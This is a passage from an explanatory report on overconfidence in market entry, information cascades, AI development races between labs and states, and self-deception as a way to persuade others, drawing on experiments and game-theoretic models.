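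Players might have entered because they expected few others to, so Camerer and Lovallo also asked them to forecast the number of entrants. The forecasts pointed mainly to overconfidence. Players entered expecting to make money themselves even when their forecasts implied the average entrant would not.

### Forgetting who else has volunteered

Camerer and Lovallo blamed the volunteers' losses on reference-group neglect, which means forgetting that the other entrants are also confident in their skill.

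Suppose a sports fan correctly believes that he knows more about sport than 80% of people. The capacity is two, and he expects six other entrants. If they were ordinary people, he would come first 26% of the time and second 39% of the time, and would gain $11.89 on average. But the invitation has attracted only people from the top 40%, and he is average among them, so he comes first less than 2% of the time and second 9% of the time, and loses $6.80 on average.

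The fan has judged his own knowledge correctly and overestimates only how he ranks among the people he will compete against. Even without a special invitation, people who enter a contest are likely to be more confident than the population they come from. Bansah and colleagues find that overconfident players expect more from a contest than accurate players do, while underconfident players tend to stay out.

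Founders may pay little attention to rivals. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, people who had considered founding a firm but decided not to, and subjects in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mostly on how capable they thought they were, and gave much less thought to how strong their rivals would be.

### Easy markets and hard ones

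If people look mainly at their own competence, they should crowd into markets that seem easy and avoid ones that seem hard. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, attribute this pattern to how little people know about others. On an easy quiz, a player underestimates the others more than herself, so she thinks she has an advantage and enters. On a hard quiz, she overestimates the others more than herself, so she thinks she is at a disadvantage and stays out.

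Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested this with 160 people who took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on. One quiz carried a $90 prize and the other $45. Players who ranked higher got more tickets in a draw for the prize. Since the larger prize was worth twice as much, about two-thirds of the players should have chosen the $90 quiz.

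About two-thirds of people chose the easy quiz, whichever prize it carried. When the hard quiz carried the $90 prize, those who chose it could expect to win $6.21 on average, compared with $1.76 for those who chose the easy one. People's beliefs about their rank helped predict which quiz they chose, more so than their estimates of their own scores.

The players expected the easy quiz to be more crowded, so they hadn't just forgotten about each other. In a second experiment, the researchers had half of another 160 people estimate their rivals' scores and choices before deciding. In that half, 65% entered the easy market, compared with 64% of the others. So reminding people about their rivals may do little to deter those who think they are better.

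The second experiment also let people stay out of both markets. Only 21% chose the hard quiz, and on average they thought they had beaten the other players on it. Hard tasks usually make people doubt themselves, but this result helps explain how founders in difficult industries can still be confident, since the people who doubt themselves don't found firms.

Entry into real industries fits the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries. Across 118 industries, new firms were more common where people felt more confident, even after the researchers allowed for how hard people thought it was to get started. But running a business may really be easier in some of those industries.

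### An attempt to repeat the result

Danková and Servátka repeated the original experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Most of Camerer and Lovallo's sessions had included only men, who are often more overconfident than women. In the new sessions, entrants earned a combined $29 a round when ranks were random and $26 when ranks depended on skill, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was slightly clearer in the six sessions that used the trivia quiz, but still weak.

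Advertising the skill test didn't increase entry either. Women who had volunteered for the sports quiz entered less often than the men, which made sense given their lower scores. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the quiz with adding numbers, which men and women did equally well, and again found that people didn't enter more often when skill counted.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding doesn't hold for groups of both sexes. However, they ran no all-male sessions, so they can't show that including women explains the different result. Men who had volunteered for a skill test entered only slightly more often than men in ordinary sessions. The original effect may depend on the task or on who took part.

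### Entering without overconfidence

A founder can accept low earnings without making a mistake. If she earns $20,000 a year less than she would in a job, but would give up $30,000 a year to be her own boss, she is right to start the firm. Another founder might give up $100,000 in salary for a 2% chance of $4 million, knowing that the chance is worth only $80,000 on average, because he likes long shots.

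Neither motive explains why Camerer and Lovallo's players entered more when skill counted, since the prizes were the same in both kinds of round and nobody became their own boss. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets that depend on something they feel competent at, and their experiment supports this. That preference could explain the extra entry. Someone who enjoys testing her knowledge might accept worse odds on a quiz than on a lottery without overrating herself.

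Ordinary errors of judgement can also produce too many entrants. Suppose 10 people have ideas that would each earn $50,000, and 90 have ideas that would each lose $50,000. In each group, one person in five overestimates the value of their idea by $60,000, and the rest underestimate it by $20,000. On average, people are $4,000 too pessimistic. All 10 people with good ideas enter, but so do 18 with bad ones, because they each expect to make $10,000.

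*Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* proves that fallible judgement can cause excess entry even when all potential entrepreneurs are underconfident. In the example, everyone who fails has overestimated the value of their idea by $60,000. A researcher who interviewed only those people would wrongly conclude that the whole population was overconfident.

People may also enter a market to find out how good their prospects are. Chen, Croson and colleagues suggest in *The impact of learning and overconfidence on entrepreneurial entry and exit* that people who keep learning about their prospects can enter too often and stay too long even if they are not biased.

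### What founders expect and earn

Surveys of real founders are harder to explain without overconfidence. Cain and colleagues summarise a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, which reported on interviews with nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs. A third were certain they would succeed, and 81% put their chances at 70% or higher, but only 39% thought that any business like theirs had at least a 70% chance. The entrepreneurs' beliefs about their own chances could be accurate on average only if at least two-thirds of their businesses succeeded.

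Those founders had already started their firms, so some may have become confident only afterwards. But founders' confidence can last for years. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 entrepreneurs in Utah for 13 months. Those who received no help overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to about 80% over a year. Among firms at least seven years old, the typical error was still 4%.

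The founders remembered their forecasts as better than they were. The researchers showed some of them their past errors every month, but these founders remained just as overconfident and tended to blame outside events for them. But founders who put more effort into testing specific ideas about their business became less prone to overestimation.

Overconfidence also seemed to make founders work too much. The typical founder's own forecasts implied that one more hour of work would bring a gain of $3 after subtracting the value of their time. After correcting the forecasts, Yang and colleagues estimated a loss of $70. A firm's accounts don't include the value of the owner's time, so long hours can raise reported profits and keep the firm in business while leaving its owner worse off. Yang and colleagues think this could help explain why people stay in business despite the low returns found in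 earlier studies. They also note that those studies often couldn't separate overconfidence from a taste for independence.

### Why people keep entering

Even if every founder who lost money learned from it, new founders could keep entering, because winners are easier to see than losers. Suppose nine people enter a market with a capacity of two in Camerer and Lovallo's game. They lose $2.22 each on average, but two of them make $33 and $17. Anyone who hears only about those two will think entering is profitable.

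Other people can also gain from an entrant's mistake. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people help their group by acting on their own information when everyone else is copying. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) uses a simple model to show how this works.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to enter a new industry, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private information that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier people chose. Ann goes first and follows her information. If Bob's information conflicts with Ann's choice, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he and Ann make the same choice, Carol should copy them regardless of her own information, and so should everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. Ann and Bob both choose wrongly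 19.5% of the time, and everyone then follows them.

Now suppose Bob slightly overrates his own information, and the others know this. He never tosses a coin, so the others can always tell from his choice what he knows. He and Ann are now both wrong only 9% of the time, and Carol's chance of being right rises from 74% to 78%. Bob is still right 70% of the time, so his bias helps the others without harming him.

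Carol would have to give up some accuracy to do the same. If she always trusted her own information, even against two people who agreed, she would be right only 70% of the time, but Dan, who decides next, would learn something new. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people fail more often for a similar reason, but their bias can persist because they also benefit from belonging to a well-informed group.

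A group needs only a few overconfident people who ignore the crowd. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) show in *How fragile are information cascades?* that the ideal number grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so a million people need about twice as many as a thousand do. These few must ignore the crowd completely, because if they are only modestly overconfident, everyone can still get stuck on the wrong choice.

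These models leave out competition, since one person's entry doesn't reduce another's profit. In Camerer and Lovallo's game, the prize is fixed and nobody learns from earlier entrants, so each person beyond capacity just loses $10. Real markets involve both competition and learning. Suppose ten restaurants open in a new district and together lose $200,000. Society still gains if diners and later restaurateurs benefit by more than that. An eleventh restaurant that copies the first ten will teach people little and mostly take the others' customers.

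### When rivals' confidence would thin the field

Overconfident entrants need not overcrowd a market if other people stay out in response. Suppose the capacity is two, everyone is equally able, and three overconfident people will enter regardless. Players who judge their own ability accurately and know this should enter only until there are seven entrants in total, when the group breaks even. Overconfidence then changes who enters but not how many, unless more than seven people are overconfident. If confident rivals will also work harder after entering, accurate players have even more reason to stay out.

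Knowing that a market will be crowded isn't enough to keep out people who, like Cain and colleagues' players, think they are better than the crowd. A rival's confidence will deter them only if it makes them doubt their own rank. They are more likely to be deterred if they can see that confidence, treat it as evidence of ability and have a good alternative, as the receivers deterred in Charness and colleagues' experiment did. Deterrence is probably also more likely in hard fields, where people already tend to underplace themselves. A confident firm might therefore have little effect on an overcrowded easy market but scare competitors away from a hard one that already had too few.

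## Underestimating catastrophe in a race that puts everyone at risk

In an ordinary contest, the only downside of going all out is the player's own effort. In a race to build a dangerous technology, speed raises a developer's chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster, which would harm the losers and people who never competed. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, only players who claim the prize can get hurt. A developer that underestimates the danger will race faster, but a disaster would harm it too.

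### What race models assume about the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

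Suppose two teams are competing, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If nobody knows how capable any team is, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by one point. It also makes a win one point less likely to end safely, but that matters only in the half of cases where the team wins. The two effects balance at a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is also 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because weak or closely matched teams reduce safety more.

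*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the odds. Learning each other's capabilities can lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time, in which states choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until they understand it better.

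In all three models, the players can be uncertain about who is ahead or whether a project will succeed, but they know how dangerous each choice is, so nobody underestimates the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that overestimating a rival's capability can also lead to excessive risk. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

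Most recent models still assume that everyone knows the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of two countries, treats the harm from a disaster as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms race if the risk is low, may race or hold back if it is intermediate, and hold back if it is high. If both firms mistook a high risk for a low one, they would therefore race where accurate firms would hold back. The model doesn't cover the case where only one firm makes that mistake.

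### One optimist and one realist

This example was made up for this report, and its numbers are not estimates of any real risk. Two developers, A and B, each choose a speed. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined speed, as in a Tullock contest. A winner with speed s finishes safely with probability exp(−s), which is 61% at a speed of 0.5 and 37% at a speed of 1. Only a safe win is worth anything, and speed has no drawback other than the risk of an unsafe finish.

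If A's speed is s and B's is t, A's chance of a safe win is s/(s + t) × exp(−s). This is highest when

t/(s(s + t)) = 1.

The left-hand side is the proportional increase in A's chance of winning from a little more speed, and the right-hand side is the proportional fall in its chance of finishing safely. B's condition is the same with s and t swapped. If both judge the risk correctly, both choose 0.5.

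Now suppose A believes the risk is half its true level, so it thinks it will finish safely with probability exp(−s/2). The right-hand side of its condition falls to 1/2. B knows the true risk and can see how fast A is going. The table also shows the results if both developers are optimists, and if A instead believes the risk is 1.5 times its true level.

| A's view of the risk | B's view | A's speed | B's speed | A wins | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
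|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 30.3% | 30.3% | 39% |
| Half the truth | Accurate | 0.828 | 0.586 | 58.6% | 25.6% | 23.1% | 51% |
| Half the truth | Half the truth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 63% |
| 1.5 times the truth | Accurate | 0.367 | 0.449 | 44.9% | 31.1% | 35.1% | 34% |

A's optimism lets it win more races than B and gives it a higher chance of a safe win than B has. But that chance is lower than the 30.3% A would have had with accurate beliefs. A expects to win safely 38.7% of the time.

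When A speeds up, B does too. B's own safety matters to it only if it wins, so when A makes B less likely to win, B has less to lose by taking risks. B's best speed keeps rising towards 1 as A goes faster. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 critique of the case for racing, similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

B's reaction accounts for about half of A's loss. If B didn't notice A's optimism and stayed at 0.5, A would choose 0.781 and win safely 27.9% of the time. So a developer that underestimates the danger does better if its rival can't tell, unlike a firm that overrates its product, which gains only if its rival notices.

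Pretending to be an optimist doesn't help either. If A judges the risk correctly but convinces B that A underestimates it by half, B speeds up to 0.586, and A can win safely at most 28.0% of the time. If A instead convinces B that A overestimates the risk by half, B slows to 0.449, and A can win safely 32.0% of the time. In a race like this one, a developer that only wanted to influence its rivals would exaggerate its caution. A developer that plays down the danger in public may believe what it says, or may be trying to impress someone else, such as investors.

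Real pessimism also helps A a little, as Heifetz and Spiegel's result for strategic complements would suggest, but it helps B more (last row of the table). *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

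The effect may be modest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts that share to almost nothing, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs cut their share to almost nothing, the chance falls to 6%.

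### How optimism could spread anyway

In the example, A does better with accurate beliefs than with optimistic ones, whether B is accurate (30.3% against 25.6%) or optimistic (23.1% against 18.4%). A board that cared only about winning safely would therefore never choose an optimist to lead A. This differs from the case of firms that overrate their products, which face a prisoner's dilemma.

Optimism could still spread if people reward whoever is ahead, since the optimist wins 58.6% of races. It could also spread because people can only study races they survived. The optimist wins 53% of the races that end safely, so survivors who counted only the winners would conclude that optimism is beneficial.

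A race can also put the most optimistic developer in front even when developers' risk estimates are accurate on average. Suppose the true risk of deploying a system is 20%, and five developers estimate it at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer that estimates 5% has the most reason to go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper on losing control of AI, warns of this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

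The optimist's lead over its rival also depends on who can cause the disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper on computing prices and safety, distinguishes races in which only the winner can cause one from races in which every competitor can. In the second kind, A and B would choose the same speeds as before, because neither can change the risk that the other creates. But each would now suffer from the other's risk even when it won. Two realists would each win safely 18.4% of the time. If A were an optimist, A would win safely 14.2% of the time and B 10.1%. Optimism therefore gives A a larger relative advantage over B than in the first kind of race, but A also gives up a larger share of its own payoff.

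### If rivals can be scared off

In the example, B has no better option than racing. Suppose it could instead leave for a project worth 25% of the prize. B would stay against a realist, because it would have a 30.3% chance of winning safely, but leave against an optimist, because that chance would be only 23.1%. An optimistic A would then be certain to win the race. Even if A kept going at 0.828, it would finish safely 43.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% as a realist facing B.

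A gains from its optimism only if B leaves more than about 26% of the time. But bystanders may not benefit, because if A keeps going at 0.828 after B leaves, the chance of disaster is 56%, higher than when both were racing. For them to benefit, A would have to notice that it no longer needed to hurry, and slow down.

A real rival's decision to leave would depend on more than its opponent's recklessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and his co-authors find that a state that is behind holds off on using a risky technology if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader, but cuts corners if it is close behind and very hostile. A leader might therefore discourage a rival by being, or seeming, far more capable, but believing that the technology is safe doesn't give the leader that advantage.

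In Gan's model, how labs respond when a rival speeds up slightly also depends on the number of labs and on how much they have to lose. If there are two labs, the other speeds up too. If there are three, the other two speed up only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they slow down a little because they have more to lose.

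Experiments give some reason to doubt that people who fall behind will back off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushes players towards unsafe choices. But such games may not capture the fear of a shared disaster. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 comparison of people and language models, unsafe choices speed up a company's progress, but only the winner can suffer a setback from them.

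### If losers also value survival

So far, losing has been as bad for a developer as a disaster. Suppose instead that losing to a rival who finishes safely is worth half as much as winning safely. Two realists then slow from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 39% to 22%. If a safe win is worth 100, each earns 58 on average.

If A now thinks that both projects are half as dangerous as they are, it speeds up to 0.410 and B speeds up to 0.311. The chance of disaster rises to 31%. A still earns more than B, 54 to 50, but 8% less than it would have earned as a realist, compared with 16% less before.

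The result is worse if A underestimates only the danger from its own project. A then thinks B's project is more dangerous than its own, so it sees winning as a way to prevent a disaster. A goes at a speed of 0.456, the chance of disaster rises to 33%, and A earns 52.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this kind of overplacement in a race between two states to deploy AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. If both states are equally likely to cause a disaster, its size doesn't affect whether a state would rather deploy first or let its rival do so, because it faces the same risk of the same disaster either way. Suppose deployment costs 30 and succeeds safely 60% of the time. Each state wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 50 (30/0.6), whether a disaster would do it 100 or 1,000 in damage. If the damage would be 100 and the prize is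 worth between 50 and about 117, each state expects a net loss from deploying but does so anyway to stop its rival from winning.

The size of the disaster matters again if a state thinks its rival is less careful. Suppose the state thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 50%. If it would lose 100 in a disaster, it now wants to go first once the prize is worth more than 33. If it would lose 200, that threshold falls to 17. So a state that trusts itself more than its rival deploys sooner the more it fears a disaster. If each state thinks it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

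Tan's result assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice states face before a race has begun. In that model, both sides can hold back if a disaster would harm them more than being first would benefit them. Tan's formula shows when a state that overrates its own safety will deploy, but not whether that state does better than it would have with accurate beliefs.

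### If the optimist is right

If A is right that its project is half as dangerous as B thinks, A still chooses a speed of 0.828 and B still responds with 0.586, but A wins safely 38.7% of the time instead of 25.6%. A's low estimate of the risk then leaves it better off in both absolute and relative terms.

Bystanders would hardly benefit, because A would use most of its safety advantage to go faster. The chance of disaster would be 38%, compared with 39% if both projects were as dangerous as B's. If both were half that dangerous and both developers knew it, they would double their speed, and the chance of disaster would stay at 39%.

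Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation, and show that making a technology safer can even increase overall risk by tempting states to deploy more dangerous versions. The effect is weaker in Gan's model. When safety research is more productive than Gan's main scenario assumes, labs race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

A developer can also race hard without being optimistic. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because staying out wouldn't protect them from a disaster that someone else caused. Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows how firms with accurate beliefs about the risk and each other can behave as if they were deluded. When two firms can see each other's decisions, they stop no later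 than a single firm would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. In several versions of the model, they stop almost that late.

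## Self-deception as a way to persuade others

A developer that plays down the danger in a race makes its rivals speed up, which leaves it worse off. It may still gain overall if the same optimism persuades people outside the race to supply money, labour or permission. A good actor could persuade them without believing what he says, but the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others.

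### How believing it could help

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, give three advantages of believing your own exaggeration. You don't show the signs that might give a liar away. You don't have the mental strain of keeping the true story and the false one apart. And if people discover that the claim was false, they may punish you less than they would punish a liar.

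The lighter punishment could matter even if sincerity doesn't make a false claim harder to detect. In the earlier example of a weak player who bluffs, a confident display was worth 6, exposure carried a penalty of 10, and the chance of exposure was 70%, so the bluffer lost 1 on average. If the penalty for an honest mistake is only 5, a sincere player gains 2.5 on average. But people have to be able to tell an honest mistake from a lie, because otherwise every exposed bluffer will say that he believed his claim.

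Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind can hold conflicting information in different places, such as conscious and unconscious memories. The researcher Hugo Mercier, quoted in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, thinks the term self-deception is misleading, because no part of us is deliberately fooling another part. The argument about persuasion doesn't require a hidden true belief, though. A founder who reads only the favourable test results and forms an honest opinion from them should be just as convincing.

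### Objections to the theory

If listeners rarely spot lies, a liar has little to gain by believing his own story. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers's argument requires people to be good at detecting lies, and that research shows they aren't. Suppose listeners catch only 10% of bluffers. With the same gain of 6 and loss of 10, a bluffer earns 5 on average, and sincerity could raise that to 6 at most. A sincere player also suffers the other consequences of his false belief, such as entering fights he will lose.

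Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, agree that people in laboratories spot lies only slightly better than chance, but suspect that spouses, recruiters and loan officers do better. A lie can also fail without being recognised, because listeners may be less impressed by a speaker who hesitates.

Another objection is that listeners will learn to discount what they hear. Suppose everyone overstates their chance of success by 20 percentage points and listeners know it. Someone with a 60% chance says 80%, and listeners credit her with 60%, so she gains nothing. But someone who accurately says 60% gets credit for only 40%. Overconfidence here protects people from being underrated, although anyone who understood the custom could add the 20 points without believing the inflated figure.

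Listeners still have reason to give some weight to confidence, because able people tend to be more confident. But as with displays meant for rivals, they can learn less from it the more common overconfidence is.

Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, accepts that the theory is plausible but says that many psychological findings conflict with it. He suggests that people may deceive better by not caring about the truth, since they then don't have to keep track of the real facts and can change their story without a belief getting in the way. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, points out that people who are blind to their own deceit will probably be worse at noticing other people's, so a founder who believes her own inflated forecasts may also believe her competitors'.

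### Confidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele ran the clearest test of the theory. In Munich, 288 people spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of 15 pattern puzzles. Each person belonged to an anonymous group of four. Half then learned that they could later earn €15 by persuading other people, face to face, that they had done well, while the other half knew nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having placed in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

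Exactly half of people can be in the top two, so accurate answers would average about 50%. People who expected to persuade others averaged 62.0%, and those who didn't averaged 57.8%. That difference loses statistical significance if one person who answered 5% is left out. But Schwardmann and van der Weele found a larger difference in a second experiment with 400 people, where those who expected to persuade others averaged 60.8% and the rest averaged 54.4%. The extra confidence was probably sincere, because nobody else would see the answers and exaggerating them was costly.

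To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers had to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They showed each would-be persuader a ball whose colour had a three-in-four chance of correctly indicating whether their result was good or poor. Some people with poor results therefore got good news by luck, and some with good results got bad news.

The other half of the subjects now acted as employers. Each employer sat in front of four persuaders in turn. Each persuader said one sentence giving the percentage chance that they had been in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the persuader's face and posture. Employers earned more if they judged correctly, and a persuader won the €15 if an employer put them in the top two of the four.

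Good news raised an employer's rating by about 5.7 percentage points among people who had done equally well. Each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by about 0.32 points. Holding the number people stated constant only reduced this effect to 0.29, so most of it seems to have come through something other than the number. This suggests that how people spoke mattered more than what they said, although Schwardmann and van der Weele conclude that the two mattered about equally.

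Together, the two halves of the experiment imply that self-deception gave a small advantage. The prospect of persuading someone raised confidence by four to six points, which would raise an employer's rating by only one or two points. A person who claimed 20 points more without believing it might have gained nearly six, if higher claims caused higher ratings. Lying was therefore still worthwhile in this setting, and sincere belief added a little more.

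The advantage also came only at the other persuaders' expense. Employers had to give the four persuaders ratings that added up to 200%, so if all four had become equally more convincing, none would have gained. The employers would not have gained either.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies by watching for fidgeting, face-touching and fast breathing. These employers seemed to recognise the persuaders who had done well and not to be swayed by persuaders' private confidence. That would be an important limit on the theory, but because of a fault in the random feedback, very few persuaders in those sessions got misleading news. The researchers therefore couldn't properly separate confidence from ability.

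### Looking for convenient evidence

People can convince themselves of something by choosing what information to look at. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to write persuasively about a fictional man called Mark. As Scientific American describes the experiment, some of the 306 participants had to make him seem likeable, some unlikeable, and the rest could describe him as they saw him. They learned about him from short videos and could stop watching whenever they wanted.

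Some participants first saw videos of Mark recycling and returning a lost wallet, then videos of him shouting at women in the street and punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Participants who were paid to praise him stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They ended up with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The essays may have been more convincing because the writers had seen less they needed to explain away, rather than because they believed what they wrote.

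Soldà and colleagues tested the same idea with beliefs about one's own performance. In an online experiment, 600 Americans took a 30-question quiz. The researchers then paid half of them first to write an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then to estimate their results accurately. The others did the two tasks in the opposite order. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in Australia. The table shows how far people's estimates were from the truth on average.

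| | Estimated first | Wrote the essay first |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, online | 1.4 answers too low | 0.6 too low |
| Own score, laboratory | 1.6 answers too low | 1.3 too high |
| Own rank, online | 19 percentage points too high | 23 too high |
| Own rank, laboratory | 4 percentage points too high | 11 too high |

Estimates were higher in every row when people wrote the essay first, though the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Online, writing the essay first brought people's average estimate of their own scores closer to the truth, because that average was otherwise too low. A motive to persuade can therefore make people more confident without making them overconfident.

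Some participants could choose ten of their answers to check before starting. Those about to write the essay had got about 80% of their chosen questions right online and 75% in the laboratory, compared with 67% and 62% for those about to estimate their results. Only the essay writers in the laboratory were looking for flattering evidence. Online, the essay writers chose a representative sample of their answers, and the gap arose because the participants trying to estimate their results accurately looked for their mistakes.

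For each extra answer that writers in these conditions thought they had got right, reviewers guessed about 0.6 more correct answers. That estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writers' confidence, but people who had just gone over their mistakes may also, for example, have had less good news to write about. In the published version, the researchers call the evidence on persuasiveness only suggestive. The essay writers also gave their estimates after writing, so some of their confidence may have come from arguing their case rather than from wanting to persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided that problem by asking people for their estimates before any interviews.

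### Debaters who come to agree with themselves

Laboratory subjects are new to the task, and people who persuade for a living might be better at separating their beliefs from their arguments. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, which randomly assign each debater a side of the motion.

Debaters drew their sides at random, so the draw was not evidence about which side was right. Yet their beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had drawn, and they became more confident in its position. In the 2019 version of the study, which covered two competitions, they also became more willing to donate money in line with that position.

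The shifts in debaters' beliefs were smaller than those in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times as large. Debaters who were only pretending to hold these beliefs should have stopped pretending when offered the larger reward.

Debaters prepare arguments for one side, so they come across more evidence for it. Someone who reasoned well would allow for that imbalance when deciding what to believe. The same applies to a chief executive who spends the week preparing to explain why her product is safe, except that she has usually chosen her side and may keep it for years.

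### Status, and what happens when the truth comes out

Persuasion can also win people respect and influence in a group. According to Scientific American, Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported in 2012 that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher social status. They also found that people they had prompted to want status rated themselves more highly on abilities that matter in business.

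A study that followed 894 Australian schoolboys over two school years found that boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular over time. Overrating their intelligence didn't predict a rise in popularity, perhaps because teenage boys cared more about sport. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or better performance. Studies like this can't rule out other causes. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that good looks or an outgoing personality could make someone both more confident and more successful with other people.

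*When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) tested whether people lose the status they gain through overconfidence once others learn the truth. Group members still viewed overconfident people positively after learning how those people had really performed. This supports the idea that people forgive honest mistakes, although the group members may not have cared much about the task.

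In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney and colleagues (2019) had participants judge possible advisers or collaborators, some overconfident and some cautious, before and after learning how well each had performed. Overconfidence made a good first impression whether candidates put it into words or showed it only in their manner. Once participants knew the results, they judged candidates who had put it into words less favorably than the cautious ones, but still preferred those who had only looked and sounded confident.

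People can hold a founder to a stated number that turns out to be wrong, but they can't easily hold her to a relaxed tone of voice. If she wants to keep her reputation, she would therefore do best to seem sure without saying exactly what she is sure of. Sincere belief would help her do that if private confidence affects others mainly through manner, as it seems to have done in Munich.

### Advisers who compete for clients

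When an audience can choose between several advisers, it can push all of them towards overprecision. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had volunteers guess people's weights from photographs and buy advice from one of several advisers, after seeing how sure each adviser was. The more confident advisers sold more, and advisers became more confident as the rounds went on. This escalation didn't happen when there was only one adviser.

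Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but the advisers' confidence influenced them more. Because advisers earned money by sounding sure, the experiment is evidence about displayed confidence and doesn't show whether the advisers believed their own answers.

A track record can correct this better when it builds up quickly. Suppose an adviser says she is 90% sure of each answer but is right only 60% of the time. After ten answers she will typically have six right. Someone who was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty tries, so a careful client should notice. After one answer the client knows very little, because even the better adviser gets one in ten wrong.

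Claims about rare disasters take far longer to test. Suppose a developer says that each new system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a critic says 10%, and the critic is right. There is still a 59% chance that the first five systems will all be safe. After five safe systems, an observer who began by giving the two estimates equal weight should think the developer's is 62% likely to be correct. Until a catastrophe happens, the evidence will favour the lower estimate.

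### Investors, recruits and regulators

The founder of an AI company has to persuade several audiences at once, and they don't all want the same news.

| | What they hope to hear | What they can check | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | The company will make a lot of money | Demonstrations, accounts, competing products | Months for a product, years for profits |
| Recruits | The work will succeed and is worth doing | What current staff say, then the work itself | Often within weeks of joining |
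| Regulators | Serious harm is unlikely | Documents, test results, reports of accidents | Slowly, and for a catastrophe perhaps too late |

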